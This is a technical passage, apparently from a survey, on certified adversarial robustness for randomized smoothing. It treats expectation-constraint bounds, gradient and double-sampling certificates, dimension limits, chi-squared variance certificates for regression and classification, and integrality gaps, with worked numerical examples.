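| Outcome | Q | ⅔P + ⅔R | Worst-case φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.267 | 0 |
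| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.467 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Q never exceeds the weighted sum, so the integral is zero and the bound is ⅔ × 0.10 + ⅔ × 0.30 = 0.267. The smallest target error that fits both tests is 0.20. A classifier that errs on 40 per cent of kind 3 and 20 per cent of kind 4 has this target error and would give all three test results.

Multipliers can be negative when the analyst knows the averages exactly. In the uniform example, the multiplier for P is −1, so a higher source error means a lower target error when the uniform error is fixed at 0.15. An analyst who knows only that the two errors are at most 0.10 and 0.15 gets a bound of 0.24, because a classifier that errs on 60 per cent of kind 4 has a source error of 0.06. To get a bound of 0.20, the analyst must also know that the source error is at least 0.10. The version of the lemma in *Towards Evading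 the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* uses one-sided limits, and its multipliers are all positive.

### When the bound becomes exact

Q lies in the *span* of the references if some choice of multipliers makes the weighted sum equal to q(x) at every x. The integral is then zero, the upper and lower bounds coincide, and the target error is λ₁a₁ + … + λₙaₙ regardless of which inputs the classifier gets wrong.

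The multipliers then add up to 1, since every distribution has total probability 1. If none is negative, Q is a mixture of the references. For example, if a hospital draws 70 per cent of its patients from one population on which the model has been measured and 30 per cent from another, the model's error at that hospital is the weighted average of the two measured errors. A negative multiplier, as in 2U − P, extrapolates beyond the measured distributions.

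An approximate match is also useful. For any multipliers, the distance between the largest and smallest possible target errors is at most

∫ |q(x) − λ₁q₁(x) − … − λₙqₙ(x)| dx,

so adding references narrows the range as their weighted sum gets closer to Q. Large multipliers have a cost, though, because they magnify any error in the measured averages. If the uniform test only places the error between 0.14 and 0.16, the target error lies between 0.18 and 0.22.

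### A gradient is an expectation

In randomised smoothing the analyst can choose the references, because the network will accept any noisy image. One candidate needs no new noise at all. Let f be 1 on noisy images that the original classifier gets right and 0 on the others, and let g(x) be the share it gets right when the noise is centred on x. The gradient of g is the vector that gives the rate at which this share changes as the centre moves in each direction. For Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ,

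∇g(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ².

Each coordinate of the gradient is therefore an average of f multiplied by a known function of the noise, which makes it an expectation constraint. The corresponding reference, εᵢp(ε)/σ², is negative on one side of x and integrates to zero, so it is not a probability density. The lemma still applies because its proof does not require positive references. The function f also does not have to be differentiable, so the analyst can estimate the gradient from the class labels alone.

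Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, used this constraint to enlarge certificates. For each perturbed point z, they solve

minimise h(z) over all smoothed classifiers h,

subject to h(x) = g(x) and ∇h(x) = ∇g(x),

and certify every z at which the minimum is above one half. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, derived the same Euclidean certificate independently.

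The most damaging perturbation points directly against the gradient. Let t be the position of a noisy image along that direction, measured from x in units of σ, and let s = r/σ for a perturbation of length r. By the lemma, the worst-case classifier is right where the likelihood ratio, exp(st − s²/2), is below the line λ₁ + λ₂t, which is the weighted sum of the references divided by p. An exponential curve crosses a straight line at most twice, so the classifier is right only in the slab −b ≤ t ≤ c.

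Write p for the measured share g(x), G for the length of the gradient, and n(t) for the standard normal density. Three equations give the certified radius r:

Φ(c) − Φ(−b) = p,

n(c) − n(b) = σG,

Φ(c − r/σ) − Φ(−b − r/σ) = ½.

The first two determine the edges of the slab, and the third finds the distance at which the share of right answers falls to one half. The gradient is longest, at n(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, when the classifier has a single flat boundary. In that case b is infinite and the radius is the familiar σΦ⁻¹(p). A shorter gradient brings the second boundary in from infinity and increases the radius. The gain is largest when the gradient is zero:

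| Share right at x | Radius from the share alone | Radius when the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 1.27σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |

The row for 0.9 applies to the earlier example of a classifier that is right within 1.645σ of x and wrong beyond that on both sides. The classifier's gradient is zero by symmetry, and the new certificate equals its true radius, so the earlier gap between the two is gone.

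Levine and colleagues present the size of these gains as a negative result. Their certificate is tight, so the share and the gradient alone cannot give a larger Euclidean radius. The gradient can be zero even if the errors lie only in two equal regions on opposite sides of x, so half of the errors can still lie in the path of the perturbation. The certificate is therefore close to the one for a classifier with half as many errors.

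Knowing the gradient helps more against other kinds of perturbation. It changes the certified region from a ball to a convex region that is symmetric about the line of the gradient and extends furthest in the gradient's direction. Only a flat boundary can produce a gradient of the maximum length, so as the gradient approaches that length, the region grows towards a half-space, even though the Euclidean radius does not improve. An adversary who may change only the red values of an image usually cannot move directly against the gradient, so the larger region gives a larger guarantee against such an adversary.

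Mohapatra and colleagues tested this on the networks Cohen and colleagues had trained. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images, certified accuracy rose substantially for perturbations of the red values and for ℓ₁ perturbations, but only marginally for general Euclidean ones. The ℓ₁ results were still below those that others had obtained with uniform noise, though uniform noise does poorly against Euclidean perturbations.

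Estimating the whole gradient would take about 10 billion noisy copies for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet one, so both groups estimate only its length. Even that took many copies. Levine and colleagues shrank MNIST digits to 7 by 7 pixels and still saw no significant increase in the radius with fewer than ten million copies.

They therefore proposed a less demanding way to learn whether errors lie on both sides of x. *Dipole smoothing* runs the classifier on pairs of opposite noisy images, x + ε and x − ε, and records how often it gets both right. The certificate equals the zero-gradient one if errors always come in opposite pairs, and the ordinary one if they never do. This frequency is an average of a product of two values of f, so it is not an expectation constraint in the sense used here. The worst classifier still has parallel flat boundaries. On CIFAR-10 and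 ImageNet, dipole smoothing improved certificates modestly, most clearly with a million samples.

### Using every derivative

The certificate would be exact if the analyst knew every derivative of g at x. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that a Gaussian-smoothed classifier equals its Taylor series everywhere, so its derivatives at one point determine its value at every other point.

This is another case of the target lying in the span of the references. Along the direction of the perturbation, the shifted density is

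q(t) = p(t) · (1 + st + s²(t² − 1)/2 + …),

and each term is a reference whose average is a derivative of g. The multipliers 1, s, s²/2 and so on shrink quickly. For a perturbation of length σ, the first six derivatives in its direction already confine the share of right answers to a range less than 0.01 wide, if the analyst knows them exactly.

However, the adversary chooses the direction, so the analyst needs the derivatives in every direction. For an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, there are about 11 billion distinct second derivatives. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, object that an exact certificate of this kind is intractable because it needs infinitely many constraints.

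### Noise-based and perfect certificates

Earlier certificates used the same noise for smoothing and for measuring the classifier. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* separates the two. The smoothing noise is part of the deployed classifier, so increasing it lowers accuracy. The measuring noise is used only during certification, so the analyst can add more of it without changing any prediction.

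The paper considers every classifier that responds to each noise distribution in a chosen family as the real one does. The *noise-based certificate* is the lowest share of correct answers that any of these classifiers can have after an allowed perturbation. The *perfect certificate* is the lowest share for the real classifier. The gap between the two certificates is the amount by which the noise-based one underestimates robustness.

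The paper shows how large this difference can be, using uniform noise in a ball of radius r around x. The classifier is wrong only inside a cone whose tip is at x. If the cone is so thin that it has no volume, the smoothed classifier is right everywhere and the perfect certificate is 1. But the measurement covers only the original ball, so the worst-case classifier is wrong on all of the shifted ball that lies outside it. The noise-based certificate is therefore the fraction of the original ball that overlaps the shifted one. For a shift of r/10, this fraction is 0.94 in two dimensions, about 0.61 in 100 dimensions and less than 0.01 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The difference tends to 1 as the dimension grows, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface.

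This extreme case depends on the noise being uniform. Gaussian noise can reach every point, so a classifier that is right on all noisy copies has a measured share of 1, and the ordinary formula gives it an infinite radius. The slab example shows that Gaussian certificates can also be too low, but by much less.

The paper also tested trained networks for this problem. If a certificate from one uniform noise distribution is the best possible at an image, the share of correct answers must fall as the noise radius grows. The test used three CIFAR-10 networks, trained with uniform noise of radius 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and increased each radius by 0.05. The share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so their certificates were too low, though the test does not measure by how much.

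Using enough noise distributions can make the difference as small as desired. The proof divides the space into a grid of small cubes and measures the classifier under uniform noise on each one. Any shifted noise distribution is close to a weighted sum of these uniform distributions, so the target is again close to the span of the references. The number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension, and ten divisions along each axis would require 10³⁰⁷² cubes for a CIFAR-10 image.

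Prior knowledge can sharply reduce the number of reference distributions needed. If the analyst knows that the boundary is a cone with its tip at x, two balls of different sizes are enough to determine its angle, and the certificate is perfect. For real networks, the paper leaves the main computation, finding the multipliers, to future work.

Noise distributions that are spherically symmetric around x are much easier to use, because the calculation reduces to two dimensions. But from them we can learn only how often the classifier is right at each distance from x, not in which directions it is wrong. The worst-case classifier's errors can therefore still all lie on the side towards which the perturbation moves. Even with unlimited distributions of this kind, the certificate is exact only if the real classifier's errors already have the worst arrangement consistent with its accuracy at each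 distance, as they do when its boundary is flat.

### Double sampling

Li and colleagues put the idea of a second noise distribution into practice with *double sampling randomised smoothing*. The analyst measures the share of correct answers under the smoothing noise and under a second distribution centred on the same image. The certificate is the smallest share at the perturbed image that is consistent with both measurements. The generalised lemma gives the worst classifier, with one multiplier for each measurement, and spherical symmetry reduces the calculation to one-dimensional integrals. Because both measurements have sampling error, the method uses the least favourable pair of values within their confidence intervals.

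In theory, one extra distribution can be enough to make the certificate exact. Suppose there are two classes and the second distribution covers exactly the region where the classifier gives the right class. The measured share under it is then 1, so the classifier is right throughout that region. The region's probability under the smoothing noise equals the first measurement, so the classifier is right nowhere else. But an analyst would already have to know the classifier to construct this distribution.

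A more practical second distribution is noise restricted to a ball around the image. Li and colleagues assume *concentration*, meaning that the classifier makes essentially no errors within a ball that contains a fixed share of Gaussian noise. They smooth with the noise that Zhang and colleagues reshaped to put more probability near the centre. Their second distribution is the same noise cut off at the edge of the ball. For large enough d, the certified radius is then at least 0.02σ√d, which is about 7.8σ for ImageNet images if they are large enough for the theorem to apply. The ordinary Gaussian formula would certify that radius only if the classifier made fewer than one error in a hundred trillion noisy copies.

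The reshaped noise is essential to this result. Standard Gaussian noise lies in a thin shell at a distance of about σ√d. A perturbation whose length is a fixed fraction of that distance moves nearly all of the shell outside the ball where the classifier is known to be right. If the classifier is wrong outside the ball, its prediction changes, so no certificate can guarantee robustness to that perturbation.

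The evidence for concentration is encouraging but limited. Li and colleagues tested a network on 89 ImageNet images, using 1,000 random perturbations of each image at each of several distances. For most images, the network classified almost all perturbations correctly up to some distance and almost none correctly beyond it. This network had been trained with standard Gaussian noise, and double sampling roughly doubled its certified radii under the reshaped noise.

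Networks trained with the reshaped noise itself gained less. Training improved their ordinary certificates but weakened the concentration on which double sampling relies. Li and colleagues compared the two certificates on 1,000 test images from each collection, with 100,000 noisy copies per image in both cases:

| Images, training method and radius | One average | Two averages |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise only, 2.0 | 25.5% | 34.1% |
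| CIFAR-10, noise only, 2.0 | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet, noise only, 2.0 | 13.7% | 18.7% |
| ImageNet, consistency training, 1.0 | 36.8% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet, consistency training, 2.0 | 19.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet, consistency training, 3.0 | 8.5% | 10.4% |

The percentages are certified accuracies. In consistency training, the network also learns to give similar outputs for differently perturbed copies of an image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the second distribution was the reshaped noise with a smaller σ, because it worked better there than a cut-off. With σ = 1, the average certified radius rose by 4 to 11 per cent, depending on the images and the training method.

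The comparison behind these gains is fair because both methods use the same classifier and the same number of noisy copies. But Li and colleagues report that combining standard Gaussian noise, strong training and the ordinary one-average formula gave similar or slightly higher certified accuracy. They suggest that training methods designed for double sampling could change this, since all the existing ones were designed for the ordinary certificate.

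### The limits in high dimension

Double sampling was partly a response to several proofs from 2020 that smoothing fails for large images when an adversary may change every value by a small amount. The size of such a perturbation is measured in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. As p increases, the ℓₚ norms give more weight to the largest changes, and ℓ∞ is their limit.

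Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that if noise protects every possible classifier against changes of up to r in each of an image's d values, its variance must grow at least in proportion to r²d in 99 per cent of those values. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the noise hides the image when d is large enough. With Gaussian noise, for example, certifying a change of 8 steps out of 255 in every value of a 224 by 224 image requires σ to be about four times a pixel's whole range, even if the classifier is right on 99.9 per cent of noisy copies.

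*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves an upper limit on the radius instead. For a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each of the d input values, the largest certifiable ℓₚ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2. For ℓ∞ perturbations the rate is 1/√d, which makes the limit seven times smaller for an ImageNet image than for a CIFAR-10 one. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so other noise in this class can increase the radius by at most a constant factor. Jamie Hayes proved a similar but looser limit in the same year, and Greg Yang and colleagues generalised Kumar and colleagues' limit.

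These proofs concern certificates that must hold for every classifier with the measured class shares. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that the limits therefore do not apply to certificates that also use higher derivatives, and *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* makes the same argument for additional noise distributions. Li and colleagues' theorem gives an example, since a Euclidean radius of 0.02σ√d guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which does not shrink as images grow.

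The argument is correct, but extra expectations can only reveal robustness that the classifier already has. If a classifier has a flat boundary that an adversary reaches fastest by changing every value equally, its true ℓ∞ radius under Gaussian smoothing is σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d, and no further measurement can increase it. Whether large images escape the limits therefore depends on where trained networks' errors lie, so the concentration assumption is the main point at issue. Sampling is also an obstacle, because when Li and colleagues allowed for a finite number of noisy copies in simulations, the growth of the radius with √d quickly weakened, though double sampling still gave a larger radius than the ordinary certificate.

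Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, reduce the dimension instead of adding measurements. They split an image of d values into two smaller ones with m and n values, where m + n = d, and smooth each separately. They start from an upper limit on the Euclidean radius that falls as 1/√d, and show that their method's limit falls as 1/√m + 1/√n. With two equal halves, this sum is about 2.8/√d, so the limit is higher by a constant factor but still falls at the same rate as d grows.

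## Using the variance of the output as well as its average

The worst cases so far make a classifier entirely wrong on some inputs and entirely right on most others. This pattern is unrealistic for the many models with graded outputs, such as a classifier that reports a confidence between 0 and 1 or a regression model that predicts an angle or an age. If such an output hardly varies under P, it has few extreme values that a shift could make common. Measuring the variance as well as the average therefore often gives a tighter bound.

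### The chi-squared bound

Let a be the average of φ under P, and let C be its variance, E_P[(φ − a)²]. Write w(x) for the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x). Its average under P is 1, provided that P produces every input that Q does. The change in the average of φ is then

E_Q[φ] − a = E_P[(φ − a)(w − 1)],

because E_P[φw] equals E_Q[φ]. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. This gives

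E_Q[φ] ≤ a + √(C · χ²(Q‖P)),

where χ²(Q‖P) = E_P[(w − 1)²] is the *chi-squared divergence*, the variance of the likelihood ratio under P. Subtracting the square root instead of adding it gives a lower bound.

The two sides are equal when φ − a is a positive multiple of w − 1. The worst function is therefore

φ*(x) = a + √(C/χ²) · (w(x) − 1),

which is affine in the likelihood ratio, meaning that its graph against w is a straight line. The Neyman-Pearson solution jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, whereas this function rises steadily.

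In the four-outcome example, let φ be a loss between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.10 under P. The chi-squared divergence is

0.1²/0.4 + 0.2²/0.3 + 0.3²/0.2 + 0.4²/0.1 − 1 = 1.208.

If the loss has variance 0.01, the bound is 0.10 + √(0.01 × 1.208) = 0.21, about half the bound of 0.40 that follows from the average alone. The worst losses on the four outcomes are 0.03, 0.07, 0.15 and 0.37, all of which are possible.

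If the variance is 0.09, the bound is 0.43, which is looser than 0.40 because the derivation doesn't require φ to lie between 0 and 1. The worst function at this variance has a loss of about −0.1 on outcome 1.

### Restoring the range

The analyst can keep all the information by maximising E_Q[φ] over functions between 0 and 1 that have average a and variance at most C. The variance involves φ², so this is no longer a linear programme, but multipliers still work because the problem is convex. With a multiplier ν for the average and κ for the variance, the best φ at each input maximises

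(w(x) − ν)φ − κφ².

This is a parabola with its peak at (w(x) − ν)/(2κ). If the peak lies outside the range, the best allowed value is the nearer end of the range. The worst function is therefore

φ*(x) = clip((w(x) − ν)/(2κ)),

where "clip" replaces negative values by 0 and values above 1 by 1. As κ shrinks towards 0, the line becomes steeper until it turns into the Neyman-Pearson jump at w = ν.

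| Variance under P | Bound from average and variance | Bound with the range as well | Worst φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄ with the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.03, 0.07, 0.15, 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.317 | 0, 0, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 0.06 | 0.369 | 0.357 | 0, 0, 0.09, 0.83 |
| 0.09 | 0.430 | 0.400 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The combined bound is never looser than the bound from the average and variance or the one from the average and range, because adding a condition cannot raise the maximum. At a variance of 0.06, the combined bound is 0.357, lower than both 0.369 and 0.40. When the variance is below about 0.021, the range makes no difference and the chi-squared formula is exact.

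If the output is always 0 or 1, knowing its variance does not improve the bound. Such an output equals its own square, so its variance is a(1 − a), which depends only on the average a. This is also the largest variance that any function between 0 and 1 with average a can have, so limiting the variance to this value excludes no function. In the example, the variance is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and the last row of the table gives the Neyman-Pearson bound. The variance helps only when it is below a(1 − a), which requires some outputs strictly between 0 and 1.

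The range of φ also matters when Q produces inputs that P never does. The chi-squared divergence is then infinite, and the variance under P does not depend on φ's values on those inputs. The combined bound remains finite because φ cannot exceed 1 there.

### Regression under Gaussian noise

In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) use this approach to certify regression models. They smooth a model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and look for the largest radius R within which no perturbation can move the smoothed prediction by more than a tolerance ε.

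For two Gaussian distributions whose centres are a distance r apart, the chi-squared divergence is exp(r²/σ²) − 1. If the model's output has variance C on noisy copies of the input, the smoothed prediction can therefore move by at most

√(C(exp(r²/σ²) − 1)).

Setting this equal to ε and solving for r gives

R = σ√(ln(1 + ε²/C)).

Suppose the model predicts an angle and the tolerance is 10 degrees. If its outputs have a standard deviation of 20 degrees under the noise, the radius is 0.47σ. If the standard deviation is 5 degrees, the radius is 1.27σ.

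The formula also shows when knowing the variance helps in classification. Suppose the average confidence in a class is 0.9 and must stay above 0.5, so that ε = 0.4. The average and the range alone give the familiar radius of 1.28σ. The formula gives 1.01σ when the confidence has a standard deviation of 0.3, as for 0/1 votes, and 1.68σ when the standard deviation is 0.1. The two methods give the same radius at a standard deviation of about 0.2.

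### Adding the gradient

Zhang and Frank then add the gradient of the smoothed prediction, which had enlarged some certificates for 0/1 classifiers. Let G be its length. A straight-line function with this gradient has variance σ²G² under the noise, so C is at least σ²G². Only the remaining variance, C − σ²G², is available for a function that curves upwards along the perturbation. The largest possible movement at distance R is

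RG + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²).

This increases with R, so a simple search finds the distance at which it reaches ε. For outputs with a standard deviation of 20 degrees and a tolerance of 10 degrees, the certified radius depends on the gradient as follows:

| σG | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Not measured | 0.47σ |
| 0° | 0.80σ |
| 5° | 0.67σ |
| 10° | 0.57σ |
| 18.9° | 0.47σ |
| 20° | 0.50σ |

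At 18.9 degrees, knowing the gradient adds nothing, because the worst function for the variance alone already has this gradient. At 20 degrees, the gradient accounts for all the variance, so the function must be a straight line and the radius is ε/G. Because the radius can fall and then rise as G grows, an analyst who has only a confidence interval for G has to use the least favourable value in that interval, as Zhang and Frank do.

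The worst perturbation points along the gradient. For an output of unlimited range, the direction of the perturbation δ affects the calculation only through G·δ, where G is the gradient vector, and this product is largest when δ and G are aligned. The analyst therefore needs to estimate only the gradient's length.

For outputs limited to a range, Zhang and Frank use the variance. If the perturbation makes an angle θ with the gradient, the function must also vary at right angles to the perturbation. This variation accounts for at least σ²G² sin²θ of the variance but does not move the prediction.

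Alignment reduces a problem with one dimension per pixel to a problem with a single dimension. Take any candidate function and, at each position t along the gradient, average it over all the perpendicular directions. This leaves its mean, its gradient and the movement of the prediction unchanged, and keeps it within the range. The variance can only fall. The search can therefore cover functions of t alone, and the worst one is

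clip((w(t) − μt − ν)/(2κ)),

with an extra multiplier μ for the gradient and with clipping at the ends of the output's range. A computer finds the three multipliers numerically. The average now matters too, since it determines how far the output can rise or fall before it reaches the end of its range. Without a range, adding a constant to every output would change nothing.

### Rotated digits and faces

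Zhang and Frank tested their certificates on a network that predicts the angle of a rotated MNIST digit, using 100 test digits, five noise levels from σ = 0.06 to 0.75, and a tolerance of 10 degrees. They compared the certificates with α-smoothing, which Rekavandi and colleagues introduced in 2024. α-smoothing discards extreme outputs before averaging. Its certificate depends on the share of outputs that fall inside an acceptable interval, so each graded output counts only as acceptable or not.

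For each method, they chose the noise level with the largest mean certified radius. Radii are Euclidean lengths in normalised pixel values.

| Method | Best σ | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Average, variance and range | 0.06 | 0.090 |
| α-smoothing | 0.06 | 0.120 |
| Average, variance, gradient and range | 0.75 | 0.210 |

The improvement on this task came from the gradient, since the certificate without it did worse than α-smoothing. With the gradient, the certificate covered all 100 digits and gave a larger radius than α-smoothing on 94 of them. At its best noise level, α-smoothing failed to certify six digits, and once σ reached 0.5 it certified none.

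The noise did not make the predictions stable by making them all alike, as heavy noise could in principle do. With the gradient certificate, 95 per cent of predictions were both within 10 degrees of the true angle and certified to a radius of 0.15, compared with 39 per cent for α-smoothing and 2 per cent for the certificate without the gradient. At a radius of 0.25, the share fell to 5 per cent even with the gradient.

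The variance was more useful on a second task, estimating the ages of people in 100 photographs to within six years. Using the average, variance and range gave a mean radius of 1.65, about twice the 0.82 from α-smoothing, and adding the gradient raised it to 2.15. α-smoothing certified nothing for 59 of the photographs.

These comparisons are slightly inexact. Zhang and Frank set a "success probability" of 0.9 for every method, but for α-smoothing this is the share of outputs that must be acceptable, while for their own method it is the statistical confidence in the estimates. The guarantees also differ, since α-smoothing keeps the smoothed output close to the original model's prediction, whereas the new certificate keeps it close to the smoothed model's prediction, which is the one in use.

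Zhang and Frank also attacked the digit predictor at σ = 0.5. For 18 digits, they found no successful perturbation of length 5 or less. For the other 82, the successful perturbations were on average 3.4 times as long as the certified radius. Two of these were shorter than the certified radius, one of them only 0.39 times as long, so those two certificates were false. Zhang and Frank attribute the false certificates to sampling error. Their confidence intervals for the variance and gradient are only approximately correct for a finite number of noisy copies.

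### Using the whole distribution of scores

Two outputs can have the same average and variance but different worst cases. Suppose one model in the four-outcome example has a loss of 0.4 on a tenth of inputs and 0.067 on the rest, and another has a loss of 0.2 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest. Both losses have an average of 0.10 and a variance of 0.01, so the variance bound is 0.21 for both.

An analyst who knows how often each loss occurs can do better. In the worst case, the first model's high losses all fall on outcome 4, and its target loss is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.067 = 0.20. The second model's high losses cover outcomes 4 and 3 and two-thirds of outcome 2, which together have probability 0.833 under Q, so its target loss is at most 0.2 × 0.833 = 0.167.

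Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, apply this idea to a classifier's confidence scores. Their smoothed classifier averages the scores over noisy copies of an image instead of counting votes, and they certify that the average will stay above a chosen level. They choose thresholds s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ between 0 and 1 and measure the share pⱼ of noisy copies whose score is at least sⱼ. Each share is the average of a 0/1 function, so the Neyman-Pearson lemma limits how far it can fall. Adding up the steps between thresholds gives a lower bound on the average score after a perturbation of length r:

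Σⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − r/σ), with s₀ = 0.

All the shares reach their lowest values together for the classifier whose score descends in steps along the direction of the perturbation, with flat boundaries between the steps. The bound is therefore tight for the measured shares.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a classifier that gives every noisy copy a score of 0.55. If the analyst knows only the average, the worst case is a score of 1 on 55 per cent of copies and 0 on the rest, and the certified radius is 0.13σ. If the analyst knows the full distribution, the radius is infinite because the score never varies. Knowing the average and that the variance is zero would be enough to reach the same result.

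They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Certified accuracy was higher than with the average score alone, for instance at a radius of 0.25. They call the improvement significant and show it as curves rather than a single number.

This result does not show that averaging scores certifies more images than counting votes. In the example with a constant score of 0.55, all the votes would agree, so ordinary smoothing would also give an infinite radius. Certifying scores is useful because votes don't record how confident the classifier was. Kumar and colleagues found that certified radii correlated little with confidence and that many ImageNet images had a large radius but a low score.

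### Variance certificates for discrete data

A variance can also make a certificate practical when the exact calculation would take too long. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) studies models that label many items at once, such as every node in a network of linked documents. Each node has a list of binary attributes, and the smoothing noise flips them at random. The goal is to flip attributes more often when they matter less to a given label, which requires different probabilities for different attributes. The running time of existing methods grows exponentially with the number of distinct probabilities.

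The chi-squared divergence avoids this problem, because 1 + χ² for independent attributes is the product of one factor for each attribute. The calculation therefore takes time proportional to the number of attributes. If the average score for the predicted class is m, with m above one half, and its variance is C, the prediction cannot change as long as

χ² < (m − ½)²/C.

Suppose the noise flips each bit with probability 0.3, so that each bit an adversary changes multiplies 1 + χ² by 1.76. If the scores have an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit on 1 + χ² is 17, and the prediction is safe against changes to any five bits. If the scores were 0/1 votes with the same average, their standard deviation would be 0.3, the limit would be 2.78, and the prediction would be safe against a change to only one bit.

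On Citeseer, a network of scientific papers, Schuchardt and colleagues report average certified radii up to three times as large as those of an earlier method by Bojchevski and colleagues. Part of this gain comes from using different noise for different labels, so they also applied the same noise throughout the network to isolate the effect of the variance. The variance certificate still outperformed the earlier one against an adversary who deletes attributes. The earlier certificate is tight for votes, but the variance certificate applies to averaged scores and uses more information about them.

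The variance certificate did much worse against an adversary who adds attributes. In a test with a different network on the same data, its average radii were at least 50 per cent smaller than the best the vote-based certificate achieved. The noise inserted an attribute with probability only 0.01, to avoid filling sparse data with false attributes. An attribute the adversary adds is therefore far more likely to appear under Q than under P, and the chi-squared divergence squares this ratio. For example, if the noise deletes attributes with probability 0.6, each deletion by the adversary multiplies 1 + χ² by 1.6, but each addition multiplies it by 16.

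## How relaxations of the exact problem behave

The basic programme is a relaxation because it also searches over functions that cannot be ordinary classifiers. Other relaxations replace the set of possible targets with a larger, simpler set. Each relaxation loosens the bound by an amount that depends on the distributions and the measured error, and in some cases the bound stays the same.

### Fractional errors and the integrality gap

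The programme lets φ take any value between 0 and 1, whereas a deterministic classifier is either right or wrong on a given labelled input. Suppose the classifier in the four-outcome example treats all inputs of one kind alike, so each φ is 0 or 1, and its source error is at most 0.15. It can then err only on kind 4, and its largest possible target error is 0.40. If fractions are allowed, the worst function also errs on a quarter of the inputs of kind 3, which raises the bound to 0.475. The increase of 0.075 is the *integrality gap*.

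The gap is zero when the budget is 0.10, 0.30 or 0.60, because the sorted outcomes then fill the budget exactly. Mullhaupt and Peng (2025) prove this in general in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*. They plot the two error rates of every test for telling P from Q, which gives a convex region, and show that every corner of the region belongs to a test without fractions, so fractions matter only between the corners.

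Gaps of this kind come from *atoms*, which are single outcomes with positive probability. Gaussian and Laplace noise have none, so any region can be divided into parts of any smaller probability. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a stronger result in 1951. For any finite number of distributions without atoms and any function φ with values between 0 and 1, there is a set whose probability under each distribution equals φ's average under that distribution. A classifier that errs exactly on this set satisfies the same expectation constraints as φ and has the same target error. The relaxation is therefore exact for such noise, however many averages the analyst measures. The result doesn't extend to constraints that limit the variance, because replacing a graded function with a 0/1 function of the same average raises the variance.

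Discrete noise, which Lee and colleagues treat, has atoms, but they are usually tiny. If the measured error is an upper limit, the gap is always smaller than the probability of a single outcome under Q, because a 0/1 function can include every outcome that the sorted solution fills completely and omit only the one it fills in part. When the noise flips each of 100 binary attributes with probability 0.3, no outcome has a probability above 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The exact 0/1 problem is also much harder to solve, because it is the knapsack problem, which has no known algorithm that is fast in every case.

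### One multiplier for several targets

The dual bound is exact for a single known Q, but a gap can open when one multiplier has to serve several possible targets. Suppose that the target in the example is either Q or a second distribution, Q′:

| Outcome | P | Q | Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With a source error of 0.15, sorting gives a largest target error of 0.475 under Q and 0.525 under Q′, so the exact bound is 0.525. The dual attains these values at λ = 1.5 and λ = 3.5, respectively. If the same λ must be used for both targets, the best choice is λ = 3. The hockey-stick divergence is then 0.10 for each target, and the bound is 3 × 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.55.

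The extra 0.025 can be interpreted as the gain from letting a coin toss decide both the classifier and the target. On heads, the classifier errs on all of kind 4 and the target is Q. On tails, it errs on all of kind 3 and the target is Q′. The source error averages 0.15 and the target error averages (0.40 + 0.70)/2 = 0.55. The dual with a single multiplier allows this pair of errors, although no fixed classifier with a fixed target can achieve it.

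The gap is zero if the same target is the worst for every λ, which is the condition Zhang and colleagues give for strong duality. Rose and Oprea prove that such a target exists for Gaussian and uniform noise under every ℓₚ limit on the perturbation. For Laplace noise, they prove it for ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ limits, but ℓ₂ limits need separate treatment.

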